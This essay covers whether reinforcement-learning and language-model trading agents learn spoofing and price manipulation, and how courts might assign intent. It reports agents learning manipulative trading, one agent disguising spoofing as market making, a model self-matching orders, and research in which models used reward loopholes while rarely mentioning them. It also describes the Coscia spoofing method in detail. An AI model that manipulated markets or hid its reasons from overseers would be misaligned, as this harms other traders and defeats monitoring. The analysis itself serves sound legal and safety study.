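*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a tactic in which a trader makes real purchases to push the price up, then sells at the higher price. This works in the paper's simulated market because a large trade moves the price only slightly more than a small one, so 20 purchases of one unit each raise the price about 15 times as far as a single sale of 20 units lowers it. The agent observed only the time, its holdings and the price. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything at the last step, as the rules required.

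Whether this was profitable depended on how much the price moved for other reasons. When the researchers based that movement on data for Microsoft shares, the agent made no statistically significant profit over 1,000 test rounds, and neither did methods that used the exact formula for how trades moved the price. When the movement was less than a fifth as large, the agent made a statistically significant profit. The agent also beat a conventional method that had the right formula but had to estimate the numbers in it from the same amount of data.

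Neither result is conclusive. In the Microsoft setting, the agent's average profit was still positive, and the researchers would have needed five or six times as many rounds to tell an average of that size from luck. In the calmer settings, the reward formula favored buying in the early steps. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed a sign in the formula, the agent sold first, so the direction of its trades came from the formula, not from anything it had learned about the market.

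An agent's reward may also include money from outside the market. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated traders who could profit from a benchmark, a published price that determines what other contracts pay. Some learned their strategies through reinforcement learning. The manipulators did worse in the market but gained more from the benchmark, so an investigator who looked only at trading profits might see no motive.

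### Agents that use language

An agent can also move prices through social media posts. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) trained an agent that chose how many shares to trade and how positive to sound about the stock, as a number from −1 to 1. A language model, Llama 3.2, turned that number into a post on a simulated social media feed. About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of posts and traded in the direction of their overall mood. The agent's reward was the change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what the number did.

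When the posts reached the second trader, the agent's average profit rose by 50%, from about $530 to $800 a session. It did better on seven of the nine securities tested.

This is weaker evidence than the spoofing experiment. Byrd measured these profits on the same hour of data that the agent had trained on and reported no significance test. Profits varied by almost $1,900 from run to run. If the 180 runs in each condition were independent, the standard error of the difference is about $200, so chance could easily explain a gain of $270. The second trader lost only about $2 more per session, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere. Byrd had also programmed that trader to believe the posts.

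Language models that place the orders themselves have a better record so far. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated sessions in which Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 either bought a set quantity cheaply or quoted prices to both buyers and sellers. No session triggered an alert for spoofing or layering patterns. The only alerts were for self-matches, in which a model's new order traded with its own earlier one. Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of the 30 sessions where it quoted prices with no reminder about conduct and no automatic block.

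This negative result is real but narrow. The models had specific, lawful tasks and made only about a dozen decisions per session. They had not trained on trading profit in the simulator, and nobody told them to make as much money as possible.

### From simulations to real markets

Byrd programmed the order-book traders in his market to follow the balance of the book. Gu and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, where one type of trader ignores the book and only the other type can be misled. If nobody reacts to a large order, placing it does not increase later profit, and training will not favor it. So these results apply to real markets only to the extent that real traders react to such orders.

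Traders do react to order-book imbalance to some extent. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, which found that trading algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs and that order-book imbalance is a key one. In their Nasdaq data, orders for the immediate sale of Apple shares arrived about ten times as often when sell orders dominated the book as when buy orders did.

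A false imbalance may have less effect than a real one, since the estimated effects of orders like Sarao's are tiny. Gould and Bonart also found that imbalance predicts prices better for low-priced stocks. In Nandi and colleagues' data from one day in 2012, Intel and Microsoft cost about $30 a share or less. Relative to the gap between each stock's best buying and selling prices, imbalance predicted the next second's price change at least ten times as strongly for those two stocks as for Apple, Amazon and Google.

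None of these experiments let an agent learn in a live market. Large records of agents trading in real markets are only starting to appear. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 customer-funded accounts in which language-model agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and says the field lacked such a record. Outside researchers who found spoofing-like orders in such data would still need the agent's instructions and training history to know whether a person had asked for the pattern.

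### What the people involved could have foreseen

The OECD raised this risk in 2021, Byrd then demonstrated it, and the AFM raised it again in 2023. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) reviewed the research and described another model that had learned to make its spoofing look like ordinary market making. A professional who builds trading agents in late 2026 can't credibly call learned spoofing unimaginable.

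Published research indicates that a trading agent can be expected to learn spoofing when it is rewarded only for profit, it can place and cancel large orders, and other traders react to the order book. These findings are enough to expect a careful designer to check for spoofing, although they give no reliable estimate of how often a live agent would learn it or how much damage would follow. They matter less for recklessness, because a published paper doesn't prove that a particular person knew of the risk and ignored it.

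In the running case, investigators should ask Company D for the model's reward, its list of actions and the market it trained in. If D rewarded only profit and trained the model among traders who reacted to the order book, it is unsurprising that the model learned to place large sell orders that almost never trade. D also had a better warning than any paper could give, because it had seen the pattern in its own tests.

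Firm A's position depends on what kind of test it ran. If it only replayed old market data, it could easily have missed the problem, because the traders in that data can't react to the agent's orders. Firm B had two alerts about its own agent, so it needed no research to know something might be wrong. Customer U had the least warning. U's agent takes instructions in ordinary English, and there is much less evidence that such agents spoof without being asked. Few retail customers would expect the instruction "make as much as you can" to lead to fake sell orders.

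## Proving human intent in spoofing prosecutions

The US anti-spoofing provision, 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C), bans trading that is spoofing or is "of the character of" spoofing. A parenthetical defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Prosecutors must prove that a person had that intent when the order entered the book, but they don't have to show that the price moved or that anyone lost money.

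### How much intent the rule requires

The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) interprets the spoofing provision as requiring intent "beyond recklessness", so a trader who recklessly floods the order book and then cancels the orders has not spoofed. Canceling as part of a good-faith attempt to trade, such as withdrawing the rest of an order after part of it has traded, is not spoofing either. But a partial trade does not automatically rule out spoofing, and a single order is enough if the trader placed it intending to cancel it.

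Trade groups asked the CFTC to also require an intent to manipulate the market, so that the rule would not cover honest traders. The agency refused because the statute contains no such requirement.

Other US rules on abusive trading require different states of mind:

| Rule | State of mind required | Must the price have become artificial? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying above the best offer or selling below the best bid | None | No |
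| Disrupting trading in the closing period | Recklessness or intent | No |
| Manipulation by fraud or deceit | Recklessness or intent | No |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel before the order trades | No |
| Commodities fraud (a crime) | Intent to defraud | No |
| Completed price manipulation | Intent to create an artificial price | Yes |

The neighboring ban on disrupting the closing period expressly covers "reckless disregard", but the spoofing ban does not. Congress evidently could have included recklessness in the spoofing ban, which supports the CFTC's reading that spoofing requires more than recklessness. A firm that knows its autonomous agent may spoof and runs it anyway is probably reckless, so it could break the rule against fraud or deceit without breaking the anti-spoofing rule.

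### The Coscia case

Michael Coscia traded futures through two programs he had commissioned, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Over about ten weeks in 2011, they placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), an opinion that is a good guide to how prosecutors can prove intent when a program places the orders.

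One round of copper trading shows the method. The records leave out the decimal point, so 32755 means $3.2755 per pound.

| Step | Small order | Large orders on the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sell 5 contracts at 32755, above the market price | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | The 5 contracts sell at 32755 |
| 2 | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell 184 contracts in total, at 32770 and then 32765 | The price falls, and Coscia buys 5 contracts at 32750 |

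The program then cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the round earned $62.50 before fees. Coscia's programs repeated this tens of thousands of times.

### Evidence from the pattern of orders

Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The very different fill rates of his large and small orders were stronger evidence against him.

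| Measure | Coscia's large orders or overall trading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that traded on Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | 0.5% of large orders | About 52% of his small orders |
| Orders that traded on CME | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Average order size divided by average trade size | About 1,600% | 91–264% for other traders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |

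The charges covered only his trading on CME, where his small orders were about 445 times as likely to trade as his large ones. On ICE, they were about 100 times as likely.

The order-to-fill ratio in the third row is the average size of a trader's orders divided by the average size of the trades that result. Suppose a trader places one order for 5 contracts, which trades, and three orders for 100 contracts each, which don't. The average order is for about 76 contracts and the average trade is for 5, so the ratio is about 1,500%. A trader whose orders are all the same size, and trade in full or not at all, has a ratio of 100%.

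A compliance director at ICE testified that most traders place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Of the traders he had looked at from that period, only Coscia canceled his large orders at a completely different rate from his small ones. This is good evidence that Coscia's trading was unusual, but jurors also had to rule out innocent explanations before they could infer intent. The history of the programs made that much easier.

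### Evidence of why Coscia wanted the programs

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. Coscia had told the CFTC that he noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, and that he built a program around lopsided markets.

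The programs cancelled the large orders in any of three situations:

- a set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds
- somebody had traded against part of the large orders
- the small order had traded in full

Together, these triggers left a large order very little chance of trading in full. When CFTC lawyers asked why the small orders had no similar protection against trading, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

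Coscia argued on appeal that many lawful orders also cancel under preset conditions. A fill-or-kill order, for instance, cancels unless it can trade in full immediately. The court answered that traders design such orders to trade if the right conditions arise, and cancel them only because of a later event. Coscia, by contrast, intended to cancel his large orders from the start.

This distinction is imperfect, because a partial trade and the end of a timer are also later events. The real difference is what the trader wants to happen. A fill-or-kill trader wants the order to trade, whereas Coscia set up his programs to avoid trading the large orders.

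Coscia also argued that his orders were real because other traders could accept them and sometimes did. The court held that the orders were still deceptive because they created a false impression of where the market was heading.

The Seventh Circuit wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that jurors could consider it all together. The court had to decide only whether a rational jury could have convicted the defendant, so its opinion doesn't establish that the trading statistics would have been enough without Park's testimony and the cancellation triggers. Cancellations alone probably aren't enough. In *CP Stone Fort Holdings v. Doe(s)*, a 2016 securities fraud case that the court discussed, a trial judge refused to assume that traders had never wanted to trade on orders merely because they later cancelled them.

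### What remains when an agent wrote its own strategy

A learning agent could produce order records exactly like Coscia's, but they would be much weaker evidence of what any person intended. Someone decided that Coscia's large orders should be cancelled when they were about to trade, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that design. Training can produce a similar pattern without anyone making such a decision, as it did with Byrd's simulated agent.

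The more often honest training produces a trading pattern like Coscia's, the weaker that pattern is as evidence of intent. Suppose that 1 firm in 100 wants to spoof, and that 90% of those firms produce the pattern. If only 0.1% of honest firms with hand-written programs produce it, a firm that shows the pattern has about a 90% chance of being one that wants to spoof. If 30% of honest firms with profit-trained agents produce it, the chance is only about 3%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rates.

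Investigators are more likely to still find evidence of purpose, but in different places. A neural network usually contains no readable cancellation rule for a programmer to explain. But people still choose the agent's reward, its possible actions, its training market and which trained version to run, and they write to one another about those choices. An email asking for the version that "fakes demand best" would be about as damaging as Park's testimony, and so would a reward for moving the price with orders that never traded. A reward for profit alone is weak evidence of intent, because honest firms want profit too.

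Using software doesn't protect a person who intends to spoof. Coscia did not choose each of his 450,000 large orders, but the court treated them as his and inferred his intent from how he had the programs designed. A firm that deliberately trained an agent to spoof would be in much the same position.

Intent is harder to judge when someone wanted only profit, then noticed that the agent's large orders almost never traded, understood that it was making money this way, and left it running. A prosecutor could argue that this person intended the later cancellations. The defense would reply that expecting cancellations is not the same as intending them. *Coscia* doesn't settle the point, because Coscia wanted a decoy from the beginning.

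Prosecutors also cannot easily avoid proving intent by calling an agent's trading "of the character of" spoofing. Coscia argued that the statute's parenthetical about intent to cancel did not define spoofing, but the court held that it did. The court also relied on the intent requirement when it rejected his claim that the law was too vague and invited arbitrary enforcement. Dropping that requirement for software would weaken one of the court's reasons for upholding the law.

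### Cases the government lost

A trader who deliberately moves a price can still win in court. In 2013 the CFTC sued the trading firm DRW Investments and its chief executive, Donald Wilson, for manipulating the price of interest rate swap futures. DRW had placed bids during the period when the exchange set the contract's daily price, and a higher price brought it larger payments on contracts it already held. Wilson admitted that he had tried to move the price, according to *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove* (Goelman, 2019).

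Judge Richard Sullivan ruled in late 2018 that the CFTC had failed to prove that the price was artificial. DRW thought the contract was worth more than its market price, and anyone could have accepted its bids.

Goelman, a former CFTC enforcement director, argued that the DRW ruling made manipulation even harder to prove. The law firm Jones Day (2018) thought the CFTC would probably police manipulation as much as before, and possibly more. Both could be right, because the CFTC can use other rules, such as the ban on spoofing, which doesn't require proof of an artificial price. But DRW would have had a good defense to a spoofing charge too, because it was willing to trade on its bids.

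A criminal case against propane traders, *United States v. Radley*, failed for a similar reason in 2009. A Texas judge found that the traders were willing to honor all their bids and did so when others accepted them, so the bids misled nobody. The people behind an agent could make a similar argument if the agent stood to gain when its large orders were filled, as it sometimes does in Cartea and colleagues' model.

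### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CFTC has cut back its enforcement but still pursues spoofing. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes a 2025 "back-to-basics" policy that focused on fraud, manipulation and harm to retail customers. By May of that year the agency had disposed of about half its open matters, several hundred in all. It also introduced a schedule of penalty discounts of up to 55% for parties that report their own violations and cooperate.

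Recent civil cases have ended in fairly small penalties, often for conduct from years earlier. In May 2026 Sidney Lebental agreed to pay the CFTC $200,000 and to stop trading futures and similar contracts for a month. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026). The alleged spoofing occurred on about 50 occasions, all in 2019, according to the CFTC's announcement, which appears in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Orders New York Trader To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2026).

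Lebental had headed a trading desk at a global financial institution. Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026) explains that his alleged spoof orders were mainly in one Treasury bond futures contract, while he wanted to trade related futures and Treasury securities. Comparing large and small orders in a single order book, as in Coscia's case, could miss this.

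Two former bank traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, settled a precious metals case that the CFTC had filed in 2019. FastBull reports that Smith must pay $200,000 and stay out of the market for three years, and that Nowak must pay $150,000 and stay out for six months. The case concerned human traders, so it doesn't show how the CFTC would treat a firm whose agent had learned to spoof.

Spoofing can still lead to prison. In June 2026, a hedge fund founder was facing five years for it (Appel, 2026, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing*). But a policy the CFTC adopted in September 2025 may make criminal cases over learning agents less likely. When its staff decide whether to refer a case to prosecutors, they consider signs that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, along with the harm, the potential gain and the person's expertise. Not knowing what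 an agent was doing would weigh against referral, though a professional trader's expertise would weigh in favor of it.

### Who intended to cancel in the running case?

The agents in the running case cancelled 98% of their large orders, which matches the rate given in Coscia's case for high-frequency traders in general. The difference between their large and small orders is more suspicious. About half of the small orders traded, compared with at most 2% of the large ones, so a small order was at least 25 times as likely to trade. This difference is smaller than in Coscia's case but easily large enough to justify asking for every party's messages and test results.

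On the known facts, nobody meets the test for spoofing. Firm A tested its agent, and nothing suggests that anyone there wanted or expected the cancellations. If the tests showed the pattern and the firm deployed the agent anyway, its legal position would be much worse.

Firm B is more exposed because it ignored two alerts. How exposed depends largely on what the alerts said and who read them. Ignoring a clear warning could be reckless, but CFTC guidance excludes reckless trading from spoofing, so a case under the rule against fraud or deceit would be more promising. A spoofing charge would become plausible if messages showed that someone at B understood the pattern and kept the agent running because it was profitable.

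Customer U wanted to make money, as Coscia did, but the instruction "make as much as you can" contains no plan to place orders and cancel them. There is no sign that Broker K knew about the pattern. Company D knew from its own tests that the model might behave this way, but it placed none of the orders, and that knowledge does not amount to intent to cancel a particular order.

The agents themselves chose to place and cancel the large orders, so a spoofing charge against any of the five would probably fail unless investigators found new evidence of human intent.

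## Can an algorithm have intent of its own?

If no person in the running case intended to cancel the large orders, the agents may have. Some lawyers reject this because they think only people can intend anything. They think a court should examine the mind of whoever wrote the software. Some computer scientists accept it, and define intent by what an agent's choices depend on. Other scholars would hold machines to objective standards instead, or treat an agent's decisions as part of the mind of the firm that runs it.

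### The programmer's state of mind

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to identify the human state of mind behind a trading program. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that offered to sell ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each when the order book was empty or nearly empty. In April 2017 the book thinned out because Quoine had failed to update some of its systems. The exchange's software then closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether for them at the best price available. That was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the going rate according to Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

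Quoine argued that B2C2 could not hold the customers to an obvious mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so the majority examined the mind of the programmer, Mr Boonen. They reasoned that a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and generally does only what its programmer has told it to do. Because both sides had chosen to trade through software with no human check, the judges found it artificial to ask what people would have agreed to face to face.

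The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He didn't; he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, so the trades were binding.

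This reasoning could help prosecutors in one way, because the majority would have taken into account anything that Boonen, or whoever was running the program, learned between the programming and the trades. Someone who discovers a problem and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on their innocence at the start.

Lord Mance dissented. He thought the majority's test required an unrealistic degree of foresight, and asked instead what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had given his own answer the morning after the trades, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have let Quoine undo the trades.

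His approach suits contract disputes better than manipulation cases. A court can take back a windfall without blaming anyone, but it is much harder to justify punishing a person for what he would have thought if he had known.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to agents that learn. A trained neural network can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, even though nobody programmed the strategy it follows. B2C2's program was deterministic and followed a strategy that someone had programmed, so the judges did not have to separate the two properties. If nobody chose the large orders, asking why the programmer wanted them won't help investigators. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a program that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

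There are still good reasons to look for a responsible person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that US law treats an AI system as property, so nobody can sue it or charge it with a crime. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations have acted through people whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents have no such person behind them.

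### Intent as what a choice depends on

It may be possible to define intent in a way that doesn't require a mind. Ashton notes that experts with access to an algorithm can inspect it, whereas a judge can't look inside a defendant's head. Experts can also rerun the algorithm under different conditions, which nobody can do with a human defendant.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intent that uses such reruns. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, too. He wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

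The formal version builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Let *a* be the action the agent took, *a′* an alternative, *Y* a set of outcomes and *U* the agent's payoff. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in *Y* if, for at least one alternative,

E[U(*a*)] ≤ E[U(*a′*, with *Y* set to what it would have been after *a*)]

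and no smaller set within *Y* meets the same condition. E means the expected value given the agent's own beliefs. The second requirement keeps out side effects such as Alice's car.

Now suppose an agent nets an average of $40 a round by placing large sell orders and buying cheaply with a small order. The large orders cost it $5 a round, mostly through unwanted trades, so the order book's reaction to them is worth $45. Without the large orders, the agent earns nothing.

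| How the order book behaves | Profit with large orders | Profit without them | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts normally | $40 | $0 | Places them |
| Never reacts | −$5 | $0 | Stops |
| Moves as if the large orders were there, even when they aren't | $40 | $45 | Stops |

The bottom row is the formal test. Since 40 is less than 45, the agent intends the reaction. The middle row holds the order book still, which is easier to simulate and gives the same answer here. When the book can't react, the large orders lose $5 a round and the agent stops placing them, so the reaction was its reason for placing them.

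The two versions can give different answers when an agent also gains if its large orders trade, as in Cartea and colleagues' model. Suppose $37 of the $40 comes from the reaction and $3 from those trades. If only the reaction is guaranteed, the agent gets $37 without large orders and still prefers to place them. If the trades are guaranteed too, it gets $40 with or without large orders. The agent then intends both the reaction and the trades, which would help the defense. Holding the book still could hide this if the trades are profitable only while the book is lopsided.

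Ashton gives a broader definition. The agent must have had a choice, must be able to observe or infer the result, and must have estimated that its action could cause the result. It must also have aimed at the result, which it did if some other action seemed less likely to cause it. Ashton argues that courts already reason this way when they infer a purpose from conduct. But the definition covers too much. A fund that sells a large holding knows that the sale will push the price down and that a smaller sale would push it down less, so the fund would "intend" the fall. On Ward and colleagues' definition it wouldn't, because the fund would still want to sell if the price were going to fall anyway.

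English criminal law sometimes treats a nearly certain side effect as intended, which lawyers call oblique intent. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds this idea to the formal definitions of intent. Oblique intent would be a poor fit for spoofing, since an honest high-frequency firm also knows that it will cancel nearly all its orders.

### The replay without cancellation

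The anti-spoofing statute requires an intent to cancel, but not an intent to move the price. A second replay therefore disables cancellation, so the large orders stay in the book until somebody trades against them or the market closes. Suppose unwanted trades now cost the agent $70 a round instead of $5, which turns its $40 profit into a $25 loss, and it stops placing the orders. That would show it had placed them only because it could cancel them.

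An honest market maker might fail this replay too, because it needs to withdraw its quotes when news arrives. The two replays are more useful together.

| Trader | If the book never reacts | If it can't cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the example | Stops placing large orders | Stops placing them |
| Honest market maker | Keeps quoting | Stops or quotes much less |
| Fund selling a large holding | Keeps selling | Keeps selling |

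An agent that stops in both cases was placing orders to get a reaction and relying on being able to cancel them. That is close to the ordinary idea of spoofing, but relying on being able to cancel an order isn't quite the same as intending to cancel it.

The difference is smaller for a fixed program than for a person. Ashton suggests that an agent that has stopped learning is arguably committed to what it will do in each situation. Its intent would be conditional, for example to cancel an order only if the market price comes close to it. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacking case that Ashton discusses, the defendant threatened to kill drivers only if they kept their keys. The Supreme Court rejected his argument that this condition meant he lacked the required intent. Other courts have sometimes accepted such arguments.

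### What the replay needs and how it can mislead

A saved copy of the agent is of little use for testing intent unless it can adapt to the altered market. Ward and colleagues discuss a video-game agent that had always found a coin at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it had never intended to get the coin.

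A trading agent whose training has finished might also keep placing large orders in an order book that no longer reacts, because nothing it observes leads it to stop. The replay would then show no intent, even though training favored those orders because the book reacted to them. Investigators could train the agent further in the altered market and see whether the orders disappear, but they would then be testing the training process as much as the agent that traded.

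The replay also needs a believable market simulator, and each side's experts would favor one whose traders reacted in ways that helped their case. The replay should arguably use the market in which the agent trained, because intent depends on what the agent expected, not on what would really have happened. As Ashton notes, English law punishes attempts at crimes that turn out to be impossible.

Experts could also disagree about what to include in the model, and a fraud charge could depend on which expert the court believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of variables and of alternative actions. Suppose that in one expert's model, the price falls because other traders falsely believe there is a big seller. The agent then intends both the false belief and the fall. If another expert treats the belief as a by-product and says the price falls because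 trading programs respond to the imbalance, the agent intends only the fall.

Changing the situation can also change an agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to its intent. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Their definition, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the extra sentence named it, or that the name shifted the balance between being helpful and harmless. A trading agent that stops placing orders when it can't cancel them may likewise be responding to a market unlike any it has traded in.

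All this is harder when there are several agents. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) restate Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent for situations with more than one agent. They assume that every agent knows the structure of the game, which is unlikely to be true of rival firms' trading agents.

### Why a positive result supplies no defendant

Even a perfect replay would show only the agent's reason for acting, and a court can't convict the agent. Prosecutors also can't easily charge its owner as an accomplice. Ashton explains that a person who helps or encourages a crime is guilty only if somebody else commits one, and software can't commit crimes. A person who deliberately uses an innocent party as a tool to commit a crime can be guilty, but only if that person wanted the crime.

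The result can still be evidence about people. Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI system's goal-directed behavior as a stand-in for intent when tracing fault back to developers, deployers and users. If a firm ran the replay before trading and saw that its agent depended on fake demand, the firm could hardly claim ignorance. Some courts treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it, so a firm that refused to run the replay because it suspected the result would be in a weak position.

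### Objective standards instead of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think it is a mistake to look for a machine's intent. They would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law holds humans liable only if they acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably.

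They argue that the law looks at a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. If people risked punishment for honest mistakes, they would avoid some useful, lawful conduct. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be intimidated.

But the firms that use programs can be deterred from useful trading. A market maker that faced penalties whenever its agent's cancelled orders foreseeably moved a price might quote less, and other investors would pay more to trade. Ayres and Balkin worked out their proposal for defamation and copyright, not for markets. English law also had trouble with a similar rule. *DPP v Smith* (1961) let courts treat the natural consequences of an act as intended. The law soon moved away from that rule, in part, by Ashton's account, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

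The lawyer Yavar Bathaee has described a further problem with spoofing. For some offenses, including spoofing, a person's reason for acting determines whether there was an offense at all. If nobody can work out why an opaque model placed an order, prosecutors can't even show that spoofing occurred. In a 2018 article, Bathaee proposed making liability for autonomous models depend on how transparent they are, what limits people set and how closely people monitor them.

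The replay is a partial answer to Bathaee, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network's internal calculations. If lawmakers dropped intent from the spoofing rule, they would need another way to tell spoofing from honest cancellation, such as a rule based on effects.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) object that Ayres and Balkin take intent too literally. Courts have never had direct access to anyone's mind, so they infer intent from conduct. Contract law can bind a man who agreed to sell his farm even if he says he was joking. On this view, courts can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people behind the agent. The two papers differ only slightly in practice, since both assign responsibility to humans.

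Gervais and Nay also ran an experiment in which an AI agent had to set up a small web server while they introduced faults such as missing files. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its approach but never changed its goal. They compare this with the persistence that courts treat as evidence of a person's purpose. The experiment is decent evidence that an agent pursues its assigned goal, but an agent told to make money may do so honestly or dishonestly. To find out whether such an agent also intends to mislead other traders, investigators need something like the replay.

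### States of mind assembled from many people

Companies don't have minds either, but US courts have sometimes attributed knowledge to them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which Gervais and Nay cite, a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. The bank could therefore know about both the withdrawals and the duty to report them, even if no single employee knew both. Without this "collective knowledge doctrine", a company could avoid liability by dividing information among its employees.

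Critics reply that combining what employees separately know doesn't establish an intent to deceive, because employees who each know half the story may not want to deceive anyone. The Bank of New England court also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In 2010 another federal appeals court, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty state of mind by pooling what its employees knew. So the doctrine may help show that a firm knew about a pattern of orders, but it only weakly supports the claim that the firm intended to cancel them.

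In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis argues that a corporation could sometimes "intend" what its automated systems decide. He draws on a philosophical theory that a notebook or calculator can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role in that person's thinking. Applying this theory to corporations would provide a defendant and stop firms from escaping liability by replacing employees with software.

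It would also treat a careful firm much like a careless one. If the agent's reason automatically counts as the firm's, testing and supervision make no difference to whether the firm is guilty of a crime that requires intent. That would be close to strict liability, but the firm would also bear the stigma of deliberate fraud. The theory is more persuasive for an agent that a firm built and relies on every day than for one that a customer switched on in a broker's app.

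### An agent's written reasoning

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent's log contained a plan to push the price down with large orders and then cancel them, it would look like evidence of intent. In one of Ward and colleagues' demonstrations, the written reasoning matched the behavior. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would first have to say "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey", and once the user had, it moved on to "banana". The match isn't surprising, because the researchers had given GPT-4 the goal and told it to reason toward that goal.

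Later research found that such records often leave out what influenced the model's behavior. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The team also trained models in six settings where a loophole earned extra reward. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. OpenAI researchers found the same year that penalizing a model for writing about cheating could teach it to keep cheating without writing about it. Newer models may behave differently, but these results are reason enough not to treat a record that shows no intent to manipulate as proof that there was none.

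An incriminating record is better evidence, especially if a replay supports it. The replay can also expose a false explanation. If an agent writes that it is selling because it expects bad news, but in the replay it stops placing large orders when the order book no longer reacts to them, it probably wasn't selling for that reason.

The records matter most if a person read them. If an employee saw the plan to cancel and let the agent continue, prosecutors would have the human knowledge that is otherwise missing. In the running case, Broker K may have such a log for Customer U's agent.

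### Testing Firm A's agent

Suppose Firm A saved the version of its agent that traded, and the two replays give the results in the example. The agent stops placing large orders when the order book doesn't react, and also when it can't cancel them. The approaches lead to different conclusions about Firm A.

| Approach | Whose state of mind counts | Conclusion about Firm A |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | The programmer's, or that of whoever ran the program | No intent, unless A's tests revealed the pattern |
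| Counterfactual test | The agent's | The agent intended the reaction, but this doesn't make A guilty |
| Ayres and Balkin | The agent's presumed intent, with A judged by what was reasonable | Depends on how well A tested its agent |
| Collective knowledge | All of A's employees together | Nobody at A is known to have noticed the pattern |
| Diamantis | The firm's, possibly including its agent's | A may have intended the reaction |

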